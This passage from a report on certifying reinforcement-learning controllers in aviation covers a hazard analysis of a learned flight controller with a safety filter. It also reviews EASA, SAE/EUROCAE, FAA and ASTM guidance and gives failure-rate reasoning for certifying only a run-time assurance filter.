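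The analysts start from six hazards, including insufficient separation, loss of control and leaving the permitted airspace. They then map the commands and measurements that pass between the components. For each signal, they ask whether a hazard could follow if a component sends it in the wrong situation, omits it, sends it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Each case that could is an unsafe control action, for which they look for causes and write requirements. These are some of the results:

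| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network proposes a command that would break a rule | Training ignored the safety constraints | Penalise breaches in training, use a filter in training, or both |
| The filter sends a command that breaks separation | A position report is wrong | Compare inputs with their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are unreasonable |
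| The filter sends a command that breaks separation | The next component expects speed in different units | Use the units and format that component expects |
| The filter sends its command late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| The filter sends no correction | Someone switches it back on after the aircraft has already broken a limit | Check the limits and warn the crew before reactivation |
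| The pilot takes over too late | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the other aircraft | End the test if this lasts too long |

The analysis lists nine possible causes of an unsafe command from the filter, and none is a badly trained network. Two involve the network sending no command. The filter then uses the network's last command or, if there has been none, assumes that the aircraft should continue its present manoeuvre. Another cause is the turbulent wake behind the lead aircraft, which the filter does not account for and the safety pilot has to watch for.

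The study does not estimate how likely these failures are. It leaves the acceptable rates of missed and needless interventions to the design process, and describes its requirements as at an early research stage. It also assumes daylight, good weather, no other traffic nearby and a lead aircraft that flies a planned manoeuvre. Many of its requirements rely on the safety pilot, so an uncrewed aircraft would need something else in that role.

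### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) explains what it means by AI assurance. A developer would have to show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared range of operating conditions. The evidence would include robustness tests, controls on the training data, and monitoring once the system is in use. EASA also asks for a workable human role, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

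The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without such answers. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the framework will cover reinforcement learning later, and a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the framework to the regulations for each field of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which gives technical guidance. That issue does address reinforcement learning, as well as automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

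Reinforcement learning needs its own guidance partly because its training data do not exist in advance. A regulator can ask whether a set of labelled runway photographs represents the runways an aircraft will use. A traffic policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the regulator would instead ask about the simulator, the reward, and the situations the policy never reached in training.

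The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are drafting a joint standard that does not yet cover reinforcement learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the scope of the draft, which describes a development process for airborne or ground-based models that learn by supervised training and do not change in operation. Developers can't use it for airborne functions at the two most critical assurance levels, A and B, on a scale that runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments, and the target for publication has slipped from June to the end of December 2026. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning. The European working group's page, *WG-114*, also lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning,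 due in June 2027.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, the US FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for systems that stop learning before they enter service. These regulations require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA considers existing software guidance inadequate, because engineers must trace software back to requirements and cannot do this for a network's weights. For now, the agency works out the evidence with each applicant in project-specific papers and wants to gain experience with low-risk functions first. It treats systems that keep learning in flight, such as Feith's Cessna controller, as a research topic and says they may need new regulations.

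The FAA also funds research on the missing methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) evaluates verification methods and run-time assurance, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The American standards organisation ASTM has published a standard that suits a reinforcement-learning policy better, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving the complex function safe at the design stage. It specifies an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, each of which must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit some crewed aircraft and ground systems.

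| Document | Covers reinforcement learning? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 (EASA) | Not yet | Proposal |
| Concept paper, Issue 03 (EASA) | Yes | Proposal; comments closed in August 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (SAE International and EUROCAE) | No, left to the second issue | Draft |
| AI roadmap (FAA) | Not specifically | A plan, not a rule |
| F3269-21 (ASTM) | Yes, as the function that the monitor bounds | Active, voluntary standard |

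An applicant who uses an active ASTM standard still needs the aviation authority to accept it as a way of meeting the regulations, and the standard itself does not approve any aircraft. An FAA employee co-wrote a paper on the standard's revision with Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, but that does not mean the agency has accepted the standard.

### The case for certifying only the filter

Certifying only the filter and its supporting parts would avoid most of the difficulties with networks, because engineers know how to specify and test a small program that doesn't learn. Developers could also improve the policy after certification, which ASTM lists as a benefit of its approach. EASA applies similar reasoning to aviation organisations' software tools, which may not need qualification if users fully and independently verify the output.

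Testing the policy and the filter separately also takes much less time than testing them together. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours and the filter fails to stop one in a million of these. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a billion hours. Testers could support the first figure with 3,000 hours in which the policy proposes no dangerous commands, and the second with 3 million scripted dangerous commands, all of which the filter stops. Supporting the combined figure directly would take 3 billion hours without a dangerous command getting through.

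However, the failures may not be independent. If one in 10,000 dangerous proposals results from a position error that also makes the filter fail, a dangerous command gets through once every 10 million hours, 100 times more often than the target. To avoid this, the filter would need a separate source of position data, which would also need certification.

The policy's behaviour still matters. If it proposed a dangerous command ten times an hour, the same filter would let one through every 100,000 hours. A certificate for the filter alone would therefore have to limit how often the policy may trigger it, and the developer would have to test each new version of the policy against that limit.

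Some tasks may also have no suitable filter. AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, has asked whether a monitor with a simple backup can work for all machine learning applications, and when it cannot. The backup needs a manoeuvre that is safe from every state the monitor allows, which may not exist in a crowded sector.

A filter for a learned traffic controller would need a traffic simulator, like the one Mallard uses, to check that a clearance ensures separation, so the filter would not be small. No detailed standard yet defines how accurate such a simulator must be.
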